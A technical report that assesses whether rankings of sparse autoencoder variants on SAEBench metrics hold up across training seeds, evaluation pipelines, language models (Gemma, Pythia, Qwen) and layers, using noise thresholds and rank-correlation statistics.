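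The audit leaves out absorption, where Matryoshka has its largest lead, because Chanin regards it as a test for one specific fault rather than a measure of overall quality. That lead is probably too large to be noise, but there is no published threshold for judging smaller absorption gaps.

### How much it moves when the SAE is retrained

To measure training-seed noise, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE on the same Gemma layer. They differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes the training sampled at each step (one, two, three or four). Chanin trained each version with three seeds and scored all 12 SAEs at nine points during training.

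Chanin then split the variation in each metric into three parts: differences between the versions, differences between random starts of the same version, and fluctuations during a single run. In simulations of pure noise, differences between the versions made up more than 0.20 of the variation less than once in a thousand tries. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit exceeded that threshold. Four are basic statistics such as the reconstruction error and the fraction of latents that ever activate. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's overall score.

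On default sparse probing with one latent, the metric in SAEBench's main probing results, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the random start for 71%. Each of the three starts had a different best version on this metric and on eight other scores, including SCR top-10 and TPP top-10. If winners were picked at random from four versions, the three starts would have three different winners 38% of the time, so nine scores out of 34 is no more than chance would produce. As Chanin says, the split winners illustrate the noise but don't add independent evidence of it.

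Seven may be too high a count, because the simulation treats the nine scores from one training run as independent, although they share a random start. Even if random starts were the only source of variation, differences between the three-run averages would give the versions about 0.25 of the variation. RAVEL's pass is therefore doubtful, since versions accounted for 0.25 of its variation and random starts for 0.26. The sae-probes pass is more reliable because random starts accounted for less than a tenth of its variation.

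These four SAEs are nearly identical, so they are hard to rank. Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at k = 50 and k = 100, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and the metrics separated these much more clearly. On sae-probes, the differences between them were five to seven times the fluctuation during training. The ratio was about four for sparse probing with one latent, slightly less for SCR with up to 20 latents, and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. The metrics also tended to produce similar rankings, which they did not for the nearly identical SAEs. However, Chanin trained only one SAE of each kind, so random initialization could account for part of any gap.

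SAEBench can probably distinguish Matryoshka from BatchTopK on several metrics. Single training runs are much less likely to rank TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU reliably, because their scores are so close. A different order among those four in another model should count as noise until repeated training runs show otherwise.

### Whether SCR and TPP measure quality at all

A metric can give stable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Karvonen and colleagues single out SCR and absorption as metrics that clearly separate the architectures, with Matryoshka ahead by 30–40%. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. The two positions are compatible because a large gap between two SAEs' scores doesn't show that the higher-scoring SAE is better.

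One of Chanin's arguments is that the scores fall during training. With 50 or more latents switched off, TPP declined for all four of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. SCR top-20, the setting in SAEBench's main results, fell by about 0.07 per billion training tokens for both BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for the Matryoshka SAE at k = 50. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the BatchTopK SAEs got worse with more training.

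The BatchTopK SAEs may really have been getting worse in this respect. Longer training might lead them to spread a concept like gender over more latents, so that switching off 20 latents removes less of it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why SCR falls as dictionaries grow. Either way, Matryoshka's lead on SCR depends on how long the SAEs trained, so it can't be compared between settings with different token counts.

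The other argument uses the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true directions are known, so it doesn't assume that more training is better. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on these activations and measured each SAE's quality as the average similarity between its directions and the true ones they best matched. Chanin then checked whether SAEs with better directions also scored higher, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

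| Metric | 10 latents off | 100 latents off | 500 latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower when 500 latents are switched off. It does fairly well with 10, but even then a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP has the opposite pattern, but its good result at 500 probably reflects something other than clean separation, because TPP correlated with quality even more strongly (+0.71) when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to have learned. For comparison, sparse probing correlated with quality at between +0.48 and +0.87 on features the SAEs could learn, depending on the number of latents and the type of task.

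Chanin also varied the artificial activations. SCR top-10 correlated with quality at +0.90 when the features' strengths varied more, and at −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. If the correlation also changes this much between real language models, SCR could track quality in one but not in another. But each variation had only five trained SAEs, and correlations between rankings of five items vary widely by chance, so the drop to −0.10 is a reason for caution rather than an established result.

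SCR and TPP have one advantage over the steadier metrics, which is that they can detect a bad decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction into the reconstruction. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and automated interpretability at 0.790, because both use only the encoder and so can't detect damage to the decoder.

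Chanin's advice looks right for TPP and for SCR with 50 or more latents. The case against SCR with 10 or 20 latents is weaker, and a large lead there is still some evidence that a variant isolates concepts well.

### What is left of the difference between Gemma and Pythia

The clearest sign that rankings might not transfer was that Matryoshka lost its SCR advantage in Pythia-160M. In Ghosh and colleagues' scores, Matryoshka led BatchTopK by 0.172 in Gemma-2-2B but trailed it by 0.093 in Pythia.

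The Gemma lead is too big to be reseed noise. It exceeds both the threshold for SCR top-20 on the 65k Gemma SAE, which is about 0.03, and the threshold for the noisiest setting on either Gemma SAE, which is about 0.15. No threshold has been measured for Pythia. The closest model in size in Chanin's audit is GPT-2 small, whose thresholds run from about 0.016 with 20 latents to 0.24 with 500. Pythia's could be higher because weak concepts make SCR erratic. Pythia's 0.093 deficit may therefore be noise.

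Karvonen and colleagues also saw the two models differ on the other three metrics, but Chanin rejects TPP, default sparse probing varies a lot between training runs, and absorption has no noise estimate. So SAEBench's comparison of Gemma and Pythia gives a reason to suspect that rankings change between models, but it doesn't establish that they do. A much better test would be to run sae-probes on several training runs of each variant in both models.

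### Automated interpretability scores depend on the pipeline

The threshold of 0.016 for automated interpretability assumes that everyone uses the same texts, the same language models and the same instructions. Papers rarely do. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these choices matter compared with the choice of SAE variant. They varied five things:

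- the text collection (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of passages used to explain a latent
- the language model that writes the explanation
- the wording of the explanation
- the SAE variant (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU)

They used four scores to measure how well an explanation describes a latent. In detection, a judge uses the explanation to pick out the passages that activate the latent. This is the closest of the four to SAEBench's automated interpretability score. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires, and in fuzzing, it checks whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the latent. Purity measures whether the passages with the strongest activations fit the explanation.

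The SAE variant accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and language model. For detection in Pythia-160M, for example, it accounted for 1%, while the text collection accounted for 60% and the draw for 20%. In the eighth combination, detection in the multilingual model Apertus-8B, the variant accounted for 15% according to the full results and 11% according to the main text.

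The Apertus figure is hard to attribute to architecture because the three SAEs, which van der Ben and colleagues trained on the residual stream at layer 16, also differ in other ways. The Matryoshka SAE has about 51,000 latents and the others about 65,000, and the number of training steps ranges from 140,000 to 300,000. The reported sparsity also implies that about 4,080 latents are active per token in the ReLU SAE, compared with about 160 in the other two, so the comparison is unfair by the standard of matching L0.

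The Apertus scores illustrate the pipeline problem, because one SAE's score differed between two experiments by as much as the largest gap between architectures. That gap, on detection, was between BatchTopK at 0.700 and ReLU at 0.618. The same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.703 in the experiment on wording and 0.617 in the experiment on explainers, even though both used the same text collection and explaining model.

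The shares overstate the problem for comparisons within a single study. If a text collection raises every variant's score equally, it adds to the variation but doesn't change the order. Some of the variation also looks like an artefact. The average simulation score in Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over five random draws. The five draws had the same order in Apertus, with similar values. Five draws have 120 possible orders, so a match would be unlikely if the samples were independent. Something tied to each draw, such as the arrangement of the test passages, probably moved all the scores together.

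Detection averages were far steadier, staying between 0.611 and 0.629 over the same draws in Pythia, which fits Chanin's low reseed noise. However, the ten best-scoring latents in one draw had little overlap with the ten best in another. It is therefore reasonable to compare variants by their average detection score if one pipeline scores them all, but not to compare averages from different papers. Zhang and Wang also point out that a plain average counts every latent equally, although a few latents carry a disproportionate share of the activation.

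### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau summarises how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of variants and asks whether the same one is ahead in both rankings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total number of pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose four variants rank as follows in three settings:

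- Setting A: Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU
- Setting B: Matryoshka, ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK
- Setting C: BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU, ReLU

Four variants form six pairs. The table shows which variant is ahead in each.

| Pair | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| Matryoshka, JumpReLU | Matryoshka | Matryoshka | Matryoshka |
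| Matryoshka, ReLU | Matryoshka | Matryoshka | Matryoshka |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
| BatchTopK, ReLU | BatchTopK | ReLU | BatchTopK |
| JumpReLU, ReLU | JumpReLU | ReLU | JumpReLU |

A and B agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. A and C agree on five and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Yet A and B have the same winner, while A and C do not. Someone who only wants to pick the best variant can use A's result for B, even though tau is 0. Someone who can't use the winner, perhaps because Matryoshka takes too long to train, needs the rest of the order to hold as well. Reporting only tau or only the winner can mislead either reader.

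Agreement also has to be compared with what chance would produce. There are n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order n variants, and a random order matches a given one with a probability of one over that number:

| Variants | Chance of the same full order | Chance of the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1/5040 | 1/7 |

With three variants, even perfect agreement is weak evidence, because it happens by chance one time in six. With four, perfect agreement happens by chance about 4% of the time, but a tau of at least 0.67 also happens one time in six. With seven, a tau of 0.62 or more happens by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

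A tau above chance is weak evidence that a ranking transfers if part of the order was already obvious. Suppose Matryoshka ranks first and ReLU last in both settings, and the other five variants are in random order in each. The 11 of 21 pairs that include Matryoshka or ReLU will agree across settings, so tau will average 11/21 ≈ 0.52. Recalculating tau without those two variants shows whether the order of the other five also transfers.

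A low tau needs the same care, because tau counts a tiny reversal the same as a large one. Van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores rank the architectures Matryoshka, ReLU, BatchTopK in Pythia and BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU in Apertus. One pair keeps its order and two reverse, so tau is −0.33. But ReLU and BatchTopK are only 0.001 apart in Pythia, as are Matryoshka and ReLU in Apertus. Counting gaps below the noise threshold as ties avoids mistaking them for reversals.

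The most useful baseline for judging whether a ranking differs between settings is how well the rankings from different training seeds agree within one setting. For Chanin's four Matryoshka versions, the average Spearman correlation between seeds was 1.0 on reconstruction error, 0.67 on sae-probes with one latent and −0.33 on default sparse probing with one latent. If the same four versions were trained on another model, a low correlation between the two models on default sparse probing would not be evidence that the models differ, because retraining on the same model already changes the order.

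## Comparing the ranking on other language models

The rankings on SAEBench's two models differ, but noise could explain part of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues add a third model, Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about eight billion parameters. They trained Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them with SAEBench. Their study is about how much training data an SAE needs and doesn't compare the variants' rankings between models, so the rankings below were calculated for this report from the paper's tables of scores.

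### Four variants on three models

The SAEs were trained on FineWeb, a large web text dataset. They work on layer 12 of Gemma, layer 6 of Pythia and layer 17 of Qwen, each about halfway through its model. They all used the same batch size, warm-up schedule and filter for unusually large activations.

The table gives the scores of the 65k SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with a target L0 of 80. The ReLU SAEs have no target L0, so the table uses the sparsest one for each model. Higher scores are better on every metric, including absorption.

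| Metric | Model | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured L0 | Gemma | 80 | 81 | 83 | 107 |
| | Qwen | 86 | 87 | 88 | 112 |
| | Pythia | 279 | 268 | 322 | 408 |
| Absorption score | Gemma | 0.980 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.482 |
| | Qwen | 0.974 | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.394 |
| | Pythia | 0.950 | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.288 |
| Loss recovered | Gemma | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
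| | Qwen | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| | Pythia | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.919 |
| SCR, 20 latents | Gemma | 0.433 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.146 |
| | Qwen | 0.372 | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.086 |
| | Pythia | −0.154 | −0.061 | 0.162 | 0.048 |
| TPP, 20 latents | Gemma | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| | Qwen | 0.314 | 0.247 | 0.132 | 0.211 |
| | Pythia | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.191 | 0.032 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Gemma | 0.782 | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
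| | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.711 |
| | Pythia | 0.706 | 0.684 | 0.700 | 0.731 |
| Automated interpretability | Gemma | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| | Qwen | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| | Pythia | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.752 | 0.717 |

RAVEL and unlearning are missing because SAEBench supports them only for Gemma models.

Each score comes from one training run, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training seeds. On Pythia, a target L0 of 80 produced SAEs with about 270 to 320 active latents, and the sparsest ReLU SAE has 408. An L0 of 268 is 35% of the length of Pythia's activation vectors, while an L0 near 80 is about 3.5% of the length in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. A different ranking on Pythia could therefore come from the much denser SAEs rather than from the model. The 16k SAEs for Pythia help to check this, because their L0 is between 118 and 138 for the same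 target (163 for ReLU).

Kendall's tau between each model's order and Gemma's gives a first overview:

| Metric | Qwen against Gemma | Pythia against Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss recovered | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SCR | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| TPP | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sparse probing | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The tau values for loss recovered are below 1 only because BatchTopK and JumpReLU tie on Gemma. With only four variants, even a tau of 0.67 could easily be due to chance, so most of these values are weak evidence on their own. The sizes of the gaps and the results from the other training runs are more informative.

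### Absorption and reconstruction keep their order

The absorption scores give the same order on all three models: Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU. If the orders were unrelated, Qwen and Pythia would both match Gemma only once in 576 tries (24 × 24). This result is more favorable to transfer than SAEBench's own, since SAEBench counted absorption among the metrics on which Pythia behaved differently.

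The top and bottom of this ranking are much more certain than the middle. Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs with a target L0 of 160, and for Gemma and Pythia they trained 16k SAEs at both targets. This gives ten combinations of model, width and target with the full training data. Matryoshka has the best absorption score in nine of them, and ReLU has the worst in all ten. BatchTopK beats JumpReLU in all four Gemma combinations but in only three of the other six. On Qwen at a target of 160, JumpReLU leads by 0.941 to 0.871. These results don't show which of the two generally has less absorption.

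How far Matryoshka leads depends on the width and L0 at least as much as on the model. This is its lead over BatchTopK in each combination:

| Width and target L0 | Gemma | Qwen | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65k, 80 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.168 |
| 65k, 160 | 0.063 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| 16k, 80 | 0.086 | not trained | 0.067 |
| 16k, 160 | 0.003 | not trained | −0.007 |

The Gemma and Pythia columns are very similar, with a large lead for wide, sparse SAEs and none for narrower, denser ones. In this comparison, switching from Gemma to Pythia at the same width and target preserves most of the lead, but switching within Gemma from a 65k SAE with a target of 80 to a 16k SAE with a target of 160 eliminates it. Absorption has no published noise threshold, so the leads of 0.03 and 0.06 may not be reliable. The larger leads are more convincing because they appear in three separately trained models.

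The reconstruction ranking is similarly consistent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recover the most loss on every model, followed by Matryoshka and then ReLU. Loss recovered is always close to 1, so the differences are easier to see in the unrecovered loss, which is 0.021 for ReLU and 0.010 for BatchTopK on Gemma, 0.023 and 0.011 on Qwen, and 0.081 and 0.039 on Pythia. ReLU leaves about twice as much loss unrecovered as BatchTopK on all three models, even though it uses more latents per token.

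Matryoshka scores only 0.003 to 0.005 worse than BatchTopK. At a target of 160, the gap is zero on Gemma, 0.002 on Qwen and 0.004 on Pythia.

On models where RAVEL is unavailable, such as Qwen, reconstruction scores don't predict which variant would do best on RAVEL. The two measures can rank variants differently at a matched L0. In Ghosh and colleagues' Gemma results at a target L0 of 80, Matryoshka has the best RAVEL score (0.607, compared with 0.584 for BatchTopK) despite its slightly worse reconstruction. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.97 between reconstruction and RAVEL across SAEBench's Gemma SAEs, but those SAEs range widely in L0, and both scores tend to rise with L0.

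### Spurious correlation removal reverses on Pythia

Matryoshka leads on SCR by 0.172 on Gemma and 0.166 on Qwen. On Pythia, JumpReLU comes first and Matryoshka last. The 0.093 gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK on Pythia could be noise, but Matryoshka trails JumpReLU by 0.316, which is more than the largest SCR threshold from Chanin's audit, about 0.24 on GPT-2 small.

The two SAEs could still come from an unlucky pair of training runs. Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with less data provide a partial check. They trained each SAE on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens as well as on the full 500 million. With two widths and two targets, this gives 16 matched pairs of Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs for each of Gemma and Pythia. Qwen has eight pairs because they trained only 65k SAEs on it.

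| Model | Pairs in which Matryoshka beats JumpReLU on SCR |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 14 of 16 |
| Qwen | 6 of 8 |
| Pythia | 0 of 16 |

The four exceptions on Gemma and Qwen all come from SAEs trained on 5 or 25 million tokens. Among SAEs trained on 50 million or more, Matryoshka wins every pair on those two models and loses every pair on Pythia.

Changing the amount of training data produces substantially different dictionaries, although it is not the same as changing the random seed. Ghosh and colleagues matched the latents of a Pythia BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens with those of the 500-million-token version. Only 15% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Training noise is therefore unlikely to explain 16 losses out of 16. Evaluation noise is harder to rule out, because SAEBench's evaluations are deterministic and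 the same quirk in the test classifiers could affect every pair.

Matryoshka beats BatchTopK in all eight pairs on Qwen but in only four of 16 on Pythia, and several of the Pythia gaps are below 0.01. The evidence for a reversal is therefore much weaker for these two architectures, which earlier comparisons concentrated on, than for Matryoshka and JumpReLU.

Dense SAEs don't explain the reversal. The 16k SAEs with a target L0 of 80 have a measured L0 of 118 for Matryoshka and 138 for JumpReLU, and JumpReLU still scores higher, at 0.204 versus −0.187 for Matryoshka.

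Karvonen and colleagues' explanation was that Pythia represents the concepts too weakly for SCR to work. The JumpReLU scores are evidence against a simple version of that explanation. JumpReLU has a positive SCR score in 14 of its 16 Pythia runs, so switching off its latents usually removes some of the unwanted concept. Matryoshka has a positive score in only three. Weak concepts may make the task harder, but they don't explain why switching off latents usually works with JumpReLU and makes the classifier worse with Matryoshka.

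Another possibility is that switching off 20 latents is too much for Pythia. A Matryoshka SAE's early latents represent broad concepts, and in a small model the latents most tied to gender may also carry information about profession. Removing them would then damage the profession signal that the classifier should use. Matryoshka's TPP score fits this, since switching off 20 latents affects the targeted class more than twice as much on Pythia as on Gemma. But the effect is even larger on Qwen, where Matryoshka's SCR score is high, so the size of the effect can't fully explain the result. Scoring the same Pythia SAEs with five latents switched off would test this and take little compute. If Matryoshka regained its lead, the number of latents switched off, rather than the variant, would explain why it lost that lead on Pythia.

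Matryoshka ranks first on TPP for all three models at a target of 80. On Pythia, it leads BatchTopK by only 0.004 and falls behind JumpReLU at a target of 160. TPP tracked SAE quality poorly in Chanin's tests, so these results add little to the case for Matryoshka.

### Sparse probing and automated interpretability

Matryoshka's probing lead over BatchTopK is 0.051 on Gemma, 0.036 on Qwen and 0.022 on Pythia. Against the Gemma noise threshold of 0.035, the Gemma lead is clear, the Qwen lead is borderline and the Pythia lead could be noise. It is mildly encouraging that Matryoshka leads on all three models, but the smaller training runs weaken the evidence. Matryoshka beats BatchTopK in five of eight pairs on Qwen. On Pythia it wins eight, loses seven and ties one, as we would expect if the two variants were equally good.

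ReLU does surprisingly well on this metric, ranking first on Qwen and Pythia and second on Gemma. It leads BatchTopK by almost the same margin on all three (0.045, 0.042 and 0.047). SAEBench's best probing scores also came from ReLU SAEs, but those had an L0 above 200. Here ReLU beats BatchTopK on Gemma with an L0 of 107. Its higher L0 doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 16k ReLU SAE for Gemma has an L0 of 84 and scores 0.806, level with Matryoshka and ahead of BatchTopK at 0.765.

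In probing with a single latent to detect a labelled concept, ReLU SAEs match or beat two of the newer designs on three quite different models, so ReLU is not the worst variant for every purpose. The same SAEs have by far the worst absorption scores, which shows that the two metrics measure different things. A ReLU latent may detect a concept in most test examples and still miss particular words that other latents detect instead.

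If the only goal is to classify text, the choice of SAE variant may matter less than whether to use an SAE at all. Zhang and Wang list several studies in which SAE latents did worse than supervised methods on supervised tasks, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues.

Automated interpretability gives the least consistent ranking. Among the three designs with a target L0, at a target of 160, Matryoshka scores highest on Gemma (0.817), while BatchTopK scores highest on Qwen (0.838) and Pythia (0.778). The order also changes within Gemma, where BatchTopK leads Matryoshka by 0.011 at a target of 80 but trails it by 0.025 at 160. Changing the target can therefore reorder these designs as much as changing the model does.

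ReLU is the exception, with the highest score on Gemma and Qwen but the lowest on Pythia, where it trails BatchTopK by 0.066, about four times the noise threshold of 0.016. Part of that gap comes from ReLU's higher L0, because scores on this metric fall as more latents become active. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' 65k ReLU SAEs for Gemma drop from 0.844 at an L0 of 107 to 0.689 at an L0 of 1,924.

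The Pythia SAEs with a target of 160 allow a fairer comparison because their L0, which runs from 362 to 409, is close to ReLU's 408. They score between 0.739 and 0.778, while ReLU scores 0.717. ReLU still comes last, but only 0.022 below the next variant. Its latents are probably less describable than those of the other variants on Pythia but not on Gemma, though confirming this would require several training runs at matched L0.

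### Interpretability and steering in three models

A ranking on one of these metrics is only useful if the metric predicts success at what the SAE is for. One common use is steering, which means pushing the language model's output towards a concept by adding a latent's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α m v

Here v is the latent's dictionary direction, m is a scale such as the latent's maximum activation, and α sets the strength. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are also better for steering, and whether this depends on the model.

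Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with 16k latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B (layer 12), Qwen-2.5-3B (layer 17) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 20). The SAEs covered five variants (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. To test steering, they sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had the model answer ten instructions. They chose the best steering strength on five and scored the answers to the other five.

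A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. The score is zero if any rating is zero, as when an answer mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction.

Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 across all 90 SAEs. It varied between models:

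| Model | Tau between interpretability and steering | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.017 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 | 0.0008 |

These tau values measure how well two metrics agree within a model, whereas the earlier ones measured whether the variants have the same order in different models. They still matter for transfer because they suggest that an interpretability ranking predicts steering performance better on some models than on others. On Gemma-2-2B, which SAEBench used for its main results, the association between the two metrics isn't statistically significant.

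Even the Qwen result is weak support for choosing a variant by its interpretability score. Each model has 30 SAEs, which form 435 pairs, but only 60 of those pairs have the same target L0. The SAEs in the other 375 differ in sparsity. If both metrics fall as L0 rises, they will rank most of those 375 pairs the same way, even if they rank the variants in opposite orders.

Wang and colleagues also calculated tau separately at each L0. It fell from 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 to 0.18 at 160 and 320, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. This removes the effect of sparsity, but each group contains five variants on three models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare SAEs for different language models. If one model were easier both to interpret and to steer, that would raise tau regardless of how the variants compare. Tau for a single model at a single L0 would be most relevant to someone choosing a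 variant, but with only five SAEs in each group, a reliable estimate would need several training runs of each.

The association between interpretability and steering also depends on which latents people steer with. Many latents barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering with the latents that changed this confidence most raised the steering score by 53% on average over an earlier selection method. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was close to zero. A ranking by automated interpretability is therefore a poor basis for choosing a variant for steering, and a direct steering test on the intended model would be more informative.

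### A different interpretability test on SAEBench's SAEs

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, including all 252 from SAEBench, with an interpretability test that accounts for how much each latent contributes. They calculated each latent's share of the total activation on every token and averaged these shares across tokens. They then divided the latents into quarters by average share and tested 20 from each quarter. This prevents thousands of rarely used latents from dominating the result.

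For each latent, a language model wrote a short explanation from 20 strongly activating passages. A judge then saw the explanation and three new passages: one on which the latent fired strongly, one moderately, and one weakly or not at all. The judge had to rank the passages by how strongly the latent fired. The score is the percentage of trials in which the judge ranked all three correctly, and guessing would give 17%.

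The table below gives the results for SAEBench's Pythia SAEs, averaged over widths and sparsity levels. The last column is the mean of the scores for the four quarters.

| Variant | Latents with the largest share | All four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| ReLU | 63.9 | 69.3 |
| BatchTopK | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| TopK | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| JumpReLU | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Matryoshka | 57.4 | 63.6 |
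| Gated | 62.4 | 63.3 |

P-anneal comes first by a clear margin in both columns. Zhang and Wang describe it as scoring consistently well across groups of SAEs, and *CE-Bench* also ranked it as one of the two most interpretable variants on Gemma. P-anneal's interpretability may therefore carry over between these two models. The five lowest averages are within 1.4 points of one another, so their order means little.

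ReLU ranks second here but came last on Pythia in Ghosh and colleagues' automated interpretability scores. The discrepancy could come from the SAEs, which differ in layer, training text and L0, or from the tests, since Zhang and Wang's requires the judge to tell strong activations from moderate ones and SAEBench's does not. It is therefore risky to conclude from one test that ReLU's latents are hard to interpret on small models.

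The latents with the largest share were usually harder to explain than the rest. The gap averaged 6.3 percentage points for SAEBench's Pythia SAEs and 2.8 for its Gemma SAEs. On Pythia, it ranged from 1.1 points for Gated to 9.8 for BatchTopK. Someone who mostly examines these latents would therefore rank the architectures differently from someone who samples latents evenly, and the difference would matter more on Pythia.

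Zhang and Wang also trained 162 SAEs of their own on three other small models: GPT-2 small, OPT-125M and a one-layer model trained on children's stories (TinyStories). They reused the same penalty strengths on each model, and the results show how a poor training recipe can be mistaken for a change in ranking. Across all the SAEs they evaluated, the median L0 was 49 for BatchTopK, 682 for JumpReLU and 1,383 for Gated. The typical Gated SAE was barely sparse, since it had more active latents than its activation vector had entries.

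On real language models, JumpReLU's latents with the largest share were not significantly harder to explain than its others, so it looked better than most variants. But on artificial activations, where Zhang and Wang controlled the sparsity directly, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs had a significant deficit, more than for any other variant. Zhang and Wang accept that tuning the penalty for each model could reverse some of their comparisons. The sparsity of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs also varied between models, with the strongest penalty producing an L0 of 107 on Gemma, 112 on Qwen and 408 on Pythia.

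The same caution applies to the count of redundant latents, meaning pairs whose dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At widths of 4k and 16k, JumpReLU had more redundant pairs than ReLU on both TinyStories and GPT-2 small. At 65k, JumpReLU still had more on GPT-2 small (346,000 against 196,000), but ReLU had far more on TinyStories (about 1.34 million against 210,000), so the ranking differed between models only at that width. Much of the count may reflect dead latents rather than duplicated concepts, because on average 52% of JumpReLU's redundant pairs and 39% of ReLU's involved a latent that never fired in the test sample.

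Zhang and Wang extended their test to larger models, using public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 SAEs are all BatchTopK, and the Gemma ones come from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. Because each model has only one variant, the extended test can't show whether a ranking holds at that scale. Comparing variants on one of these models requires training the missing ones.

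## Comparing the ranking at different layers

Comparisons between language models usually change the layer as well. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs at only one layer of each model, so we can't tell from their results whether a ranking holds at another layer of the same model. Testing that would mean training the same variants with the same recipe at several depths of one model and comparing them at matched L0. With three variants, three depths and three random starts each, this would require training 27 SAEs for a single L0.

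Each layer is a new setting because the residual stream changes quickly with depth. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports results for a GPT-2 small SAE trained at layer 8 and applied to nearby layers. The SAE's FVU was 0.14 at layer 8, 0.30 at layer 7, 0.25 at layer 9 and 1.38 at layer 10, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Anyone who moves to another layer therefore needs a new SAE and has to decide again which variant to use.

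Many comparisons change either the SAE variant or the layer, but not both. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) covers TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs with shared optimizer settings, but only at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but only with JumpReLU. The JumpReLU paper did compare variants at three layers, and the next section covers its results. Most of the other evidence comes from SAEs that different groups trained and released.

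### Deleting single-token latents at every layer

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares released SAEs across the full depth of several models. It studies single-token latents, which respond almost exclusively to one word and its close variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These latents are convenient because one can find the latent for the same word in two SAEs and compare the two latents directly.

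The study covers 3.9 million latents in six models. Its deletion tests use three main families of SAEs, plus one layer of GPT-2 small:

| Family | Variant | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B |
| Llama Scope | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B |
| Community SAEs | BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B |

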